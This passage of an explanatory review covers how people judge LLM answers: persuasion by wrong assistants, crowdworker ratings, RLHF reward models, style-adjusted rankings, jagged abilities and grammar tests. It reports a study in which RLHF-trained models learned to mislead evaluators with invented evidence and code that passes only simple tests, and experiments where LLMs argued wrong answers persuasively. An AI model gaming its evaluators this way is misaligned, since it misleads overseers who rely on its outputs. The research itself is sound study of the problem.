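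The result is poor partly because many web pages support popular misconceptions. Another weakness is that the method matches names without checking whether the page agrees with the claim. Any search result that mentions both Paris and Germany would be a perfect match for "Paris is the capital of Germany". The consistency check can detect made-up answers that change each time, but not mistakes that the LLM repeats.

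A panel based on this score would give readers almost no help in spotting false answers, but the large effect of the ideal panel suggests that they would follow it anyway. Nobody in the study saw a panel that made mistakes, so it is unknown how soon readers would stop trusting one.

### Assistants that are always wrong

People might learn from experience which sources to trust. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who ran the Turing tests with ELIZA, investigated this with three colleagues in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an LLM, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers afterwards.

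The researchers told the LLM which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. In an experiment with 420 students, the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the LLM argued for a wrong answer. Only some of the students learned the correct answer after each question. Some saw a one-line hint that named an answer instead of having a discussion.

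| Advice on the last question | Persuaded after four right answers | Persuaded after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who received feedback relied much less on an LLM that had been wrong. Without feedback, the difference in reliance based on the LLM's record (38% versus 48%) was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment, which used questions participants were unsure about, those without feedback changed 89% of their answers in response to an LLM that had been wrong four times and 90% in response to one that had been right four times.

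Participants without feedback had noticed some of the errors. In the earlier experiment, they estimated that the LLM had said incorrect things more often when it had argued for wrong answers. They were also harder to persuade of false answers than of true ones during the first four questions. Yet they did not rely on the LLM any less on the last question. The employers on Freelancer.com who stopped paying more for tailored applications could see how the work turned out, but someone who asks an LLM about history or a family quarrel may never see so clearly whether the answer was good.

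The comparison with hints shows that the LLM's text mattered. On the last question, conversations with the LLM persuaded 42% of students, while hints persuaded only 17%, even though both recommended the same kind of answer. But the conversations also contained arguments, calculations and replies to objections, so we can't attribute the difference to fluency alone.

A comparison with human persuaders has the same limitation. In the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of conversations and with human advisors in 65%. The human advisors were native English speakers, so they could presumably write grammatical and coherent messages. But GPT-5's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, while the humans used it in 13%. GPT-5 probably persuaded more people partly because it had more to say about the questions.

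Knowledge gave people some protection against being persuaded of false answers. Across the four experiments, participants who were about 50% sure of their original answer were almost as easy to persuade of a false answer as of a true one. Among those who were 90% sure, the LLM was about 17 percentage points more successful when it argued for a true answer than for a false one. Participants who considered themselves experienced in a subject were no harder to persuade, and Steyvers and colleagues also found that self-rated expertise did not help readers judge an LLM's answers. Participants who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade.

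These persuasion rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. The LLMs had instructions to be as persuasive as possible and permission to invent facts, whereas everyday assistants mostly make unintended mistakes. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers. The effect of feedback is more likely to hold elsewhere, because it appeared with both conversations and hints.

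### Crowdworkers and imitation models

Developers pay people to rate LLM answers and use the ratings to compare and train models. Raters' mistakes can therefore affect the model that everyone else uses, whereas a reader's mistake affects one decision.

In the spring of 2023, several groups tried to copy ChatGPT cheaply by training smaller, freely available models on its answers. The developers of one such model, Vicuna, claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built and tested a series of these imitation models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. About 70 crowdworkers compared the imitations' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated about 70% of the best imitation's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of academic knowledge, factual questions and programming,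 training on a broad range of ChatGPT's answers made the models no more accurate, and sometimes less.

One example shows how the crowdworkers could have been misled. Gudibande and colleagues asked ChatGPT and an imitation model how one machine learning method improves on another. Both answers opened with an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary. ChatGPT's list was mostly correct. The imitation's answer sounded authoritative, but the researchers judged it completely inaccurate. A crowdworker without training in the subject would have had little besides the presentation to judge by.

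Imitation probably transfers style more easily than knowledge because every ChatGPT answer shows its style, while any particular fact may appear in only one answer or none. The researchers confirmed part of this by training a model on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to factual questions like those in one of the tests. The model's accuracy on that test rose sharply, so imitation could improve what a model knew when the examples covered the right material.

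The crowdworkers' ratings reflected a real improvement as well as style, because the imitations stayed on task while the original models often failed to follow instructions. The researchers had also removed programming prompts from the human comparison because crowdworkers could not judge them reliably. The ratings and the tests therefore measured partly different things. The mistake was to treat a preference for the imitations' answers as evidence that the imitations had ChatGPT's abilities. GPT-4 made similar judgments as a rater, so replacing people with an LLM did not solve the problem.

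In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) warn researchers who simulate societies with LLMs that believable dialogue does not show that the simulated people decide as real people do.

For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo instructed LLMs to vary how assertive and complex their answers were, and had crowdworkers mark the errors. Crowdworkers were less likely to notice factual errors in assertive answers, and they gave factual accuracy too little weight in their overall preferences. Because the researchers varied the tone, this is better evidence than Zhang's uniformly fluent texts that style affects judgments of truth. But assertiveness is only one aspect of style, and a hesitant sentence can be just as fluent as an assertive one.

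### How rewarding approval can favor polish over correctness

Raters' errors matter most when developers train a model to win their approval. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), usually has three steps:

1. People grade or compare the model's answers. They prefer correct answers but miss some errors, and they also like answers that are clear, detailed or confident.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgments, because asking people about every answer would cost too much. The reward model learns the raters' blind spots along with their good judgment.
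3. The LLM writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Training of this kind can favor polish when correctness is harder to improve, even if raters care more about correctness. Suppose, with invented figures, that a correct answer earns 3 points and each step up in polish earns 1. If a round of training could either raise the share of correct answers by 1 percentage point or improve polish by half a step, the first would add 0.03 points to the average score and the second would add 0.5.

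Approval can also rise without any improvement in correctness if the model's errors become harder to notice, and this can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone. Suppose that 60 of 100 answers are right and that raters approve all of these, plus 16 of the 40 wrong ones, for a total approval of 76%. Training then discourages the 24 errors that raters caught, and 12 of them are replaced by errors that raters miss. Approval rises to 88%, but still only 60 answers are right, and raters now approve 28 of the 40 wrong ones, up from 16.

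Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in small LLMs with about 7 billion parameters. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained two versions of it, one with a reward model based on judgments of this task and the other with a reward model based on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two LLMs. Another model wrote programs. People then judged whether answers from before and after training were correct, without being told which were which.

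| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Share of judgments that were wrong | Share of wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judgments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After the task-specific training, evaluators judging answers to the passage questions were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They reported that the trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with arguments that were consistent but untrue.

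The evaluators had three minutes for each question, but the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people more than ten minutes to read, so they had to search for relevant parts or rely on the model's argument. The experiment represents hurried rating fairly well, but it does not show that careful experts would be misled as often.

In the programming experiment, evaluators had ten minutes per program and could run it on examples of their own. A preliminary study had found that they usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests available for each problem. After training, the model wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' simple tests. Approval rose even though the programs were less readable than before, so fluency cannot explain the increase. The model had improved at what its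 evaluators checked, which was performance on simple tests rather than style.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect misleading answers from the model's internal activity. Their method had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs, but it did no better than chance on their own models.

### Style-adjusted rankings and checkable rewards

Most of these results come from models that are now obsolete, and developers have since changed how they rate and train LLMs. In August 2024 the operators of Chatbot Arena introduced a ranking that adjusts for style, and in 2025 they made it the default. An ordinary ranking of this kind gives each model a strength and estimates the chance that users prefer model A to model B from the difference:

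log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B

The adjusted version adds terms for differences in length and in formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + effect of style differences

Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of about 0.41. A's answers are longer, and a length advantage of this size is estimated, from the votes on all models, to add 0.30. The remaining difference in strength is 0.11, so A would be expected to win only about 53% of comparisons if the answers were equally long. When the operators first made this adjustment, smaller models such as GPT-4o mini dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 rose.

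The adjustment makes it harder for a developer to raise a model's ranking with longer answers and more bullet points. But it can also remove deserved credit, since some answers are longer because they contain more useful information. It doesn't correct for assertiveness or flattery unless the operators measure those too. It also doesn't check facts, so if users prefer a confident falsehood to a cautious truth of the same length, the adjusted ranking will still reward the falsehood.

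Imitation has also become more successful since 2023. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions to problems. One with 7 billion parameters then scored 55.5% on the AIME, where R1 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek had started from a model already trained for mathematics, and the examples showed how to solve problems as well as how to present answers. The result therefore agrees with what Gudibande and colleagues found when their examples matched the test, but it means that their title no longer holds for imitation in general.

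Using a computer to check answers and reward correct ones, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, removes the rater's taste from training. But this works only as well as the check. Wen and colleagues also used a computer to reward the programming model they trained, but it ran only two easy tests, so it rewarded programs that failed harder ones. Developers still need someone's judgment for advice, essays and other answers without an agreed solution, as DeepSeek did for R1.

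Trusting fluent text also becomes less risky as models become more accurate. A reader who believed everything GPT-3.5 said in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues would have been wrong 45% of the time. If a model got 95% of the same questions right, the same reader would be wrong only 5% of the time, without being any better at spotting errors. Readers may then have less reason to check, and each remaining error may be harder to find.

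## How people generalise from single AI answers to overall ability

Nobody can test an LLM on everything, so people generalise from the few answers they have checked when deciding whether to trust it with other questions. In doing so, they often assume that someone who solves a hard problem can solve easier ones, and that someone who fails an easy problem is weak overall.

A single answer is a fairly good guide to a person's overall ability, for much the same reason that vocabulary predicts general intelligence. It is a worse guide to an AI system's ability, because AI systems' abilities are uneven, or "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that reach expert level on many challenging tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives the example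 of a word problem about picking kiwis, which mentions that five of them were a bit smaller than average. The kiwis' size doesn't affect the count, but in 2025 researchers from Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when irrelevant details like this were added to problems.

One assumption can lead to both the fluency error and the mirror error, as a hypothetical system shows. The table lists five tasks, starting with the one people find easiest. One observer has seen only the system's polished essay, and another has seen only its failure to count letters.

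| Task | Actual result | Prediction after seeing the essay | Prediction after seeing the letter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the r's in "strawberry" | Wrong | Right | (seen) |
| Write a grammatical paragraph | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Plan a week's meals on a budget | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Write a polished essay | Right | (seen) | Wrong |
| Solve an olympiad problem | Right | None | Wrong |

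The observer who saw the essay expects the system to plan the meals well, which is the fluency error. The observer who saw the letter count expects it to fail at writing a grammatical paragraph, which is the mirror error. Each gets only one prediction right. If the system had managed the three easiest tasks and failed the other two, as a person might, the same assumption would have caused no mistakes.

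Experiments on this assumption provide only indirect evidence about the two errors. Participants learned whether an AI system's answers were right or wrong and then judged how well it would answer other questions. The researchers did not compare fluent answers with clumsy ones or ask what participants thought of a system's grammar. The results therefore concern how people use their judgement of one answer to predict others, however they reached that judgement.

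### Expecting similar ability across topics

In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) asked 203 online workers to answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an "AI system". The researchers had chosen LLMs that were about as accurate as the people on each topic.

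A third of the participants never learned the true scores. On average, they expected the AI system to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12 and another person to beat them by 0.8. The rest saw the true scores after every set, but after 16 sets they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points above equally accurate people.

To find out how participants thought about ability, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method for analyzing tests. It treats a score as depending on a difference:

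expected score depends on (ability − difficulty of the questions)

They compared a version in which participants credited the other player with a single ability and one with a separate ability for each topic. The second version predicted participants' estimates better for both people and AI systems, so participants had noticed some strengths and weaknesses. But participants expected an AI system's abilities to be much more closely correlated than a person's, even though the true scores varied across topics in nearly the same way for both.

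After the first round of feedback on the less accurate AI systems, participants lowered their estimates in all four topics by a similar amount, although their estimates for mathematics and video games had on average already been too low. Kelly and colleagues call this a "general intelligence" bias. They used only trivia questions and ran the experiment in January 2023, when many participants probably had little experience with LLMs.

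### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

Even within one subject, people have to guess which questions an AI system will find hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that they partly substitute what people find hard:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly someone projects human difficulty onto AI. This matters because a question's difficulty affects how much an answer reveals about ability. In an invented example, a strong student answers 98% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, while a weak student answers 80% and 10% correctly. A correct answer to a hard question is then six times as likely from the strong student, and a wrong answer to an easy question is ten times as likely from the weak one.

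Suppose a strong AI system and a weak one have the same overall averages as the students, 79% and 45%, but each scores as well on questions people find hard as on those they find easy. An observer starts out 50% confident that a given student or system is the strong one. The table shows how confident the observer should be after seeing one answer.

| Answer observed | Student | AI system |
|---|---|---|
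| Hard question, right | 86% | 64% |
| Easy question, right | 55% | 64% |
| Hard question, wrong | 31% | 28% |
| Easy question, wrong | 9% | 28% |

An observer who judges an AI system as they would a student will be too impressed when it gets a hard question right and too discouraged when it gets an easy one wrong.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international mathematics test for schoolchildren. They measured human difficulty by the share of adults who got each problem wrong. A 2023 version of ChatGPT solved over 82% of the problems, and its success was almost unrelated to human difficulty. Participants nevertheless gave it about a 90% chance of solving the problems that people found easiest and 65% for the hardest. For a randomly chosen person, their estimates fell from about 85% to 30%.

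Participants then estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw its right or wrong answer to a different problem, and revised the estimate. For each 10 points of difficulty in the different problem, estimates rose about 1.6 percentage points more after a right answer and fell about 0.8 points less after a wrong one. In an interview for Zaino's (2025) *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms*, Raux says that people overreact both to successes on hard problems and to mistakes on easy ones. His experiment supports both claims, but the effect of difficulty was about twice as large for successes.

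### All-or-nothing decisions

Projection can also distort decisions about when to use AI. Someone who assumes an AI system has a single overall level of ability will expect it to be either better than a person at every task or worse at every task. They will never choose to split the work between the person and the system, even when that would be best.

In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, people solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI system solved 66% of each. Participants chose whether to give each of up to 60 practice problems to the AI or to a person, and saw the result each time. They then decided who would solve ten more problems of each type. Giving only the high-school problems to the AI would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving it everything and 10.1 for giving it nothing.

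The researchers introduced the AI to some participants as "Morgan", with a humanlike logo, and to others as a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave it all the problems, compared with 15% in the black-box group. This fits the idea that a humanlike presentation encourages projection. The black-box description also lowered expectations of the AI from the start, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. This sample had only 117 participants. In an earlier sample of 309, the black-box description again made people less likely to give the AI all the problems, but it did not lead more of them to the best way to split the problems. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which problems people find hard.

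### Unreasonable mistakes by a parenting chatbot

A field experiment tested a related kind of projection, based on how understandable a mistake seems. Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData, matches each question to a prepared answer that people have checked. When it fails, it typically gives a good answer to a different question. If a parent asks for the best brand of car seat, advice on where to install one is useless, but the mistake is understandable. Advice on brands of baby food is equally useless, and the mistake is much harder to understand.

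Dreyfuss and Raux recruited 905 people who were parents, expecting a child or trying to have one. Each read five real conversations with Dewey, three with useful answers followed by two with useless ones. The useless answers were understandable misreadings for one group and strange ones for the other. Other parents had rated the two kinds as equally useless.

The strange answers lowered participants' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Participants could then choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of articles, and those who had seen strange answers were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the chatbot. They were about 2 points less likely to use it within three weeks, a difference of only around ten people. Clumsy writing is unlikely to explain these results, since all the answers came from the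 same library of checked answers.

The participants may not have been making a mistake. They had seen only five conversations and did not know how Dewey chose its answers, so a bizarre reply could reasonably make them doubt it. Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that projection is irrational. When people know little about a system, human performance is a natural starting point for judging it, and may help them learn faster than if they judged every task separately.

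Raux suggests to Zaino that developers could account for such reactions in training, because some mistakes damage trust more than others. This would help if it removed the strange mistakes. But if it only replaced them with equally frequent mistakes that seem more reasonable, users would trust the chatbot more without getting better answers.

### The human generalization function

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied generalization across many more topics. They use the term "human generalization function" for how seeing an LLM's answer to one question changes people's beliefs about its chances on another. In their survey, participants read a question and estimated how likely an LLM was to answer it correctly. They then saw the unnamed LLM's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers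 collected 18,972 such judgments on questions from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics, logic and moral reasoning.

In a pilot with randomly paired questions, most answers did not change participants' estimates. People therefore do not treat every answer as evidence of overall ability. To collect more informative cases, Vafa and colleagues used a language model to find pairs likely to change people's minds.

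These changes followed regular patterns. BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict whether an answer would change people's estimates with an AUC of 0.81. A simpler method that used only whether the answer was correct reached 0.60, and GPT-4, given ten examples, reached 0.64. BERT predicted more changes after wrong answers than after right ones. For example, it predicted that a correct answer to a basic question about color would do little to change beliefs about a difficult chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would be more likely to change them. This is consistent with people assuming that anyone who fails an easy task will fail a hard one.

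LLMs often broke these patterns. One participant saw Meta's Llama-2 correctly track which positions the players on a soccer team had swapped, and became more confident that it would solve a second problem with almost the same wording, but Llama-2 got that problem wrong.

The researchers then asked how well people's expectations would match eight LLMs, using BERT's estimates in place of people's actual beliefs. If *b* is a person's confidence that the LLM will answer correctly, each question scores:

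*b* if the LLM is right, and α × (1 − *b*) if it is wrong

A larger α means a heavier penalty for misplaced confidence. Each value of α corresponds to a user who relies on the LLM only when their confidence is at least α ÷ (1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. Vafa and colleagues scaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1.

| Confidence required before use | GPT-4 | Alpaca, a much smaller model |
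|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%. At 99%, the score depends almost entirely on people's confidence in answers that turn out to be wrong. A more capable model gives people more correct answers to generalise from, so they may also become more confident about the questions it will get wrong.

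Vafa and colleagues imagine two models, one that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user correctly sees the first model's limits and gives it only arithmetic questions, but assumes the second can do all three subjects and gives it questions on each. With 100 questions per subject, the first model gets 100 right and none wrong, while the second gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If each correct answer earns one point and each mistake loses *c* points, the second model scores 200 − 100*c*, which is less than the first model's 100 whenever *c* is greater than 1.

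The example explains how a more capable model could be worse for its user, but there is only limited evidence that this happens with real LLMs. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at the 99% threshold was only 0.013, and the researchers calculated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions. They also used BERT to estimate what people would believe after seeing a single answer, whereas someone who uses an LLM every day sees many answers and may learn where it fails.

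### An experiment in which easy errors did not matter more

Research on older, simpler algorithms conflicts on how people react to errors. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described "algorithm aversion", the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake and to judge it more harshly than a human advisor. Other researchers have found cases of "algorithm appreciation", in which people prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people react more strongly to a generative AI tool's errors when the task is easy.

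The 577 participants, all American adults, watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, from a simple chain of three boxes to complex arrangements of seven. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn $0.50 for each success. A computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool.

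Anthis and colleagues registered their hypotheses before seeing the results. As they had predicted, more errors led to lower bids, averaging $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Bids averaged $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = .161).

This seems to contradict Dreyfuss and Raux, but the design of the tasks may explain much of the difference. Their participants saw one answer, whereas the participants who bid saw all ten attempts. Anyone who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams also saw it succeed on hard ones, so they had both discouraging and encouraging evidence. With the invented figures for students, an observer who sees a student get a hard question right and an easy one wrong is 38% confident that the student is strong, compared with 35% if the results are reversed. In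 the Rasch model, a simple and widely used form of item response theory, only the number of correct answers matters when everyone attempts the same questions. People could therefore fully assume that the tool finds the same things difficult as humans do, and still bid about the same whether it failed on the easy diagrams or the hard ones.

The bids were also an insensitive measure. A participant who thinks the tool will succeed half the time should bid up to $0.25. If participants had expected the success rates they had seen (90%, 70% and 50%), they would have bid $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Their actual bids fell by only 6 cents across that range instead of 20, perhaps because they had to write the tool's instructions themselves and doubted they could do it well. Any effect of difficulty on bids would probably have shrunk too. The researchers had planned the sample to detect differences of about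 5 cents, so the study could have missed a smaller effect. On a questionnaire about how useful participants expected AI to be, easy errors did have a significantly worse effect than hard ones (p = .036).

Familiarity with AI may also matter. Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on easy tasks bid significantly less than those who saw five on hard tasks. Participants who followed the subject more closely showed no such difference, possibly because they already expected AI to fail at some easy tasks. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory subgroup analysis, so another experiment would need to confirm it.

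Anthis and colleagues' explanation is that people may not mind an unhumanlike pattern of errors if they can see what the pattern is. A calculator is superhuman at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, yet people rely on it without hesitation because they know what it can do. In the experiment, the errors fell at one end of a visible scale from simple to complex. They propose a follow-up in which errors depend on something harder to notice, such as unusual characters in a diagram's labels, and expect this to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do.

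## Why poor reasoning does not show poor command of language

Researchers can test an LLM's grammar directly, and even models that reasoned badly have done well on such tests in English. People who see an AI system fail at a simple task may therefore be wrong to expect its grammar to be poor. But some grammar tests also require reasoning, so a model can fail one because it reasons badly and seem not to know the language.

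### What the critics claim

In their New York Times essay *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) accuse ChatGPT and similar programs of "amorality, faux science and linguistic incompetence". Most of the essay is about thinking. It argues that these programs can describe and predict but not explain, and it includes a conversation in which ChatGPT declines to take a side on whether making Mars habitable would be moral. ChatGPT's evasions are in correct English, so they are not evidence of linguistic incompetence.

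The essay bases its argument about language on the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". English speakers understand it to mean that other people can't get through to John. According to the essay, an LLM may well take it to mean that John refuses to talk to people, by analogy with "John ate", which means that John ate something. The essay's reason is that such programs "cannot explain the rules of English syntax".

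This is close to the mirror error, because it infers a failure of language from an inability to explain. Most English speakers can't explain the rule either. The essay itself describes children as building their grammar unconsciously, while linguists laboriously work out an explicit version of it. It also reports no test of any LLM on the sentence. Marcus, in *Caricaturing Noam Chomsky*, defends the essay's conclusions but concedes that it made little contact with the empirical literature. (Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of LLMs.)

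Chomsky's main objection doesn't depend on LLMs making mistakes. He and his co-authors claim that LLMs learn humanly impossible languages as easily as they learn possible ones. An impossible language has rules that no human language uses, such as forming a question by reversing the order of the words. A theory of human language should explain why such rules never occur, and a system that would learn them just as readily can't explain this. In an email that Marcus prints, Chomsky adds that better performance would only make this flaw clearer. He could make the same argument if an LLM's English were perfect, so he has not made the mirror-image error.

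Researchers can test the claim that LLMs learn impossible languages as well as real ones. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models on English and on altered versions of it, some with shuffled or reversed word order. The models learned ordinary English more easily, which counts against the claim, though it does not show that they learn as children do.

Other critics say they are not disputing the grammar. In *Noam Chomsky and GPT-3* (May 2022), Marcus wrote that GPT-3 produced "remarkably fluent sentences by the bushel", then listed failures of thought. A version of GPT-3 had invented experts who recommended eating a sock after meditation, and a very large neural network had scored at most 80% on simple three-digit arithmetic. He concluded that such systems reveal little about the human mind. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz,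 2023) similarly acknowledges LLMs' impressive performance but rejects the claim that they refute Chomsky's approach to language. A common argument for this position is that LLMs learn from vastly more words than a child hears.

The strict mirror error is therefore hard to find in these writings. Mahowald and colleagues, who described it, attribute it to "some critics" without quoting anyone who commits it. A looser version, inferring a general lack of understanding from one failure, came up in an exchange between Marcus and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. A former student of Hinton's had asked ChatGPT how many legs the rear left side of a cat has, and it answered four. Hinton put the question to a young man with a learning disability, who also said four, though he got by well in everyday life. Hinton asked whether one misunderstanding could show that someone understands nothing.

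Marcus answered that a broken clock is right twice a day without understanding time, and that a simple statistical model could write mostly grammatical text without understanding grammar. Both men have a point. Neither a single failure nor a few successes can show whether an ability is present, so researchers have to test grammar systematically.

### Testing grammar with pairs of sentences

Linguists have long tested theories of grammar by asking speakers which sentences sound acceptable. With an LLM, researchers can instead look at the probabilities the model assigns. They use a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature so that only one is correct. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, give the example of "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", taken from work by Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank.

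A model that predicts text assigns a probability to each word given the words before it. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence:

P(sentence) = P(first word) × P(second word, given the first) × P(third word, given the first two) × …

The figures below are invented, and they treat each word as one token.

| Word | Grammatical sentence | Ungrammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|
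| Every | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| child | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| has / have | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| studied | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Whole sentence | 0.0000000002 | 0.000000000004 |

Both sentences are very improbable, as nearly all sentences are, but the model passes because it assigns the grammatical one 50 times the probability of the other. Researchers often express this as a difference in surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability. In base 2, the ungrammatical sentence has about 5.6 bits more surprisal.

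According to *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025), the linguists Danny Fox and Roni Katzir object that LLMs do not distinguish correctness from likelihood. Pairing the sentences partly answers this objection. The probability of a single sentence is a poor guide to its grammar. For example, "The axolotl abdicated" is correct but much less likely than many common mistakes. The two sentences in a minimal pair share nearly all their words, so the rarity of those words largely cancels out when their probabilities are compared.

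Researchers have also tested models on nonsense such as "The colorless green ideas I ate with the chair", after which the model has to rate *sleep* as more likely than *sleeps*. Familiar word combinations are little help, and the nearest noun, *chair*, is singular and would take the wrong verb. Mahowald and colleagues report that models have handled agreement well in several languages, even on such sentences. But these tests don't show that a model separates grammar from likelihood, as people do when they recognize that a sentence is bizarre but grammatical.

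BLiMP is a widely used collection of minimal pairs covering many English constructions. One pair contrasts "The truck has clearly tipped over" with "The truck has ever tipped over", which is unacceptable because *ever* normally needs a setting such as a question or a negative. The 2023 BabyLM competition invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, roughly what a ten-year-old might have heard. One entry scored 86% on BLiMP, compared with 89% for people and 50% for guessing. The result is too old to show what the best systems can do now, but it does show that a model can learn most of the grammar in BLiMP from far less text than companies use to train LLMs.

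Memorization is unlikely to explain all of this. LLMs were somewhat sensitive to the construction in "Surprising though I know it may be", where the opening word belongs with a verb in a later clause, even though researchers found only 58 examples of it in a corpus of 7 billion sentences. In another study, researchers gave the language model BERT invented words in phrases such as "the blick" and "they dax", then tested whether it preferred "I went to a blick" to "I went to a dax". BERT learned this preference only partly, and only after repeated examples.

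A model that scores high on such tests may still differ from people in ways the score doesn't show. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) points out that linguists' theories determine what BLiMP and similar collections contain, so these collections may miss differences that no theory predicted. The paper instead looks for pairs of sentences on which two models disagree and asks people which sentence is more probable.

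### A construction with the right form and a missed meaning

Minimal pairs test whether a model prefers the right form, but a speaker also has to know what the form means. LLMs recognized the form of the comparative correlative, as in "the better the syntax, the better the semantics," but had trouble inferring what follows from it. A critic who saw only the failed inference might conclude that the models had never learned the construction, although they had learned its form.

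This is a less clear case of formal competence without functional competence than Mahowald and colleagues present it to be, because they count the way word meanings combine in a sentence as part of formal competence. Someone learning English has not mastered the construction if they put the words in the right order but think the sentence means only that the syntax and the semantics are both good. The models' trouble therefore has at least two possible explanations. They may not have learned that the construction links two changes, or they may have learned this but been unable to draw the conclusion.

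As a control to separate these explanations, a researcher could tell the model that whenever the syntax improves, the semantics improves too, add that the syntax has improved, and ask about the semantics. If the model answers correctly, it can make the inference, so its earlier failure points to a gap in its English. If it fails this test too, the problem is more likely the inference. The same control works for other constructions.

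### Asking a model for a verdict

A researcher can simply ask an LLM whether a sentence is correct, instead of comparing probabilities. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" about 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical. The sentences covered eight grammatical phenomena, such as the order of adjectives, and each model was asked about each sentence ten times.

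| Model | Answers that were right | Answers that were "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 57.0% | 75.0% |

The second model came close to always saying yes, which would have made it right half the time. Its two percentages imply that it accepted about 95% of the grammatical sentences and about 84% of the ungrammatical ones, so whether a sentence was grammatical made little difference to its answer. The models were also inconsistent. On average, about two of a model's ten answers to the same sentence differed from its more common answer.

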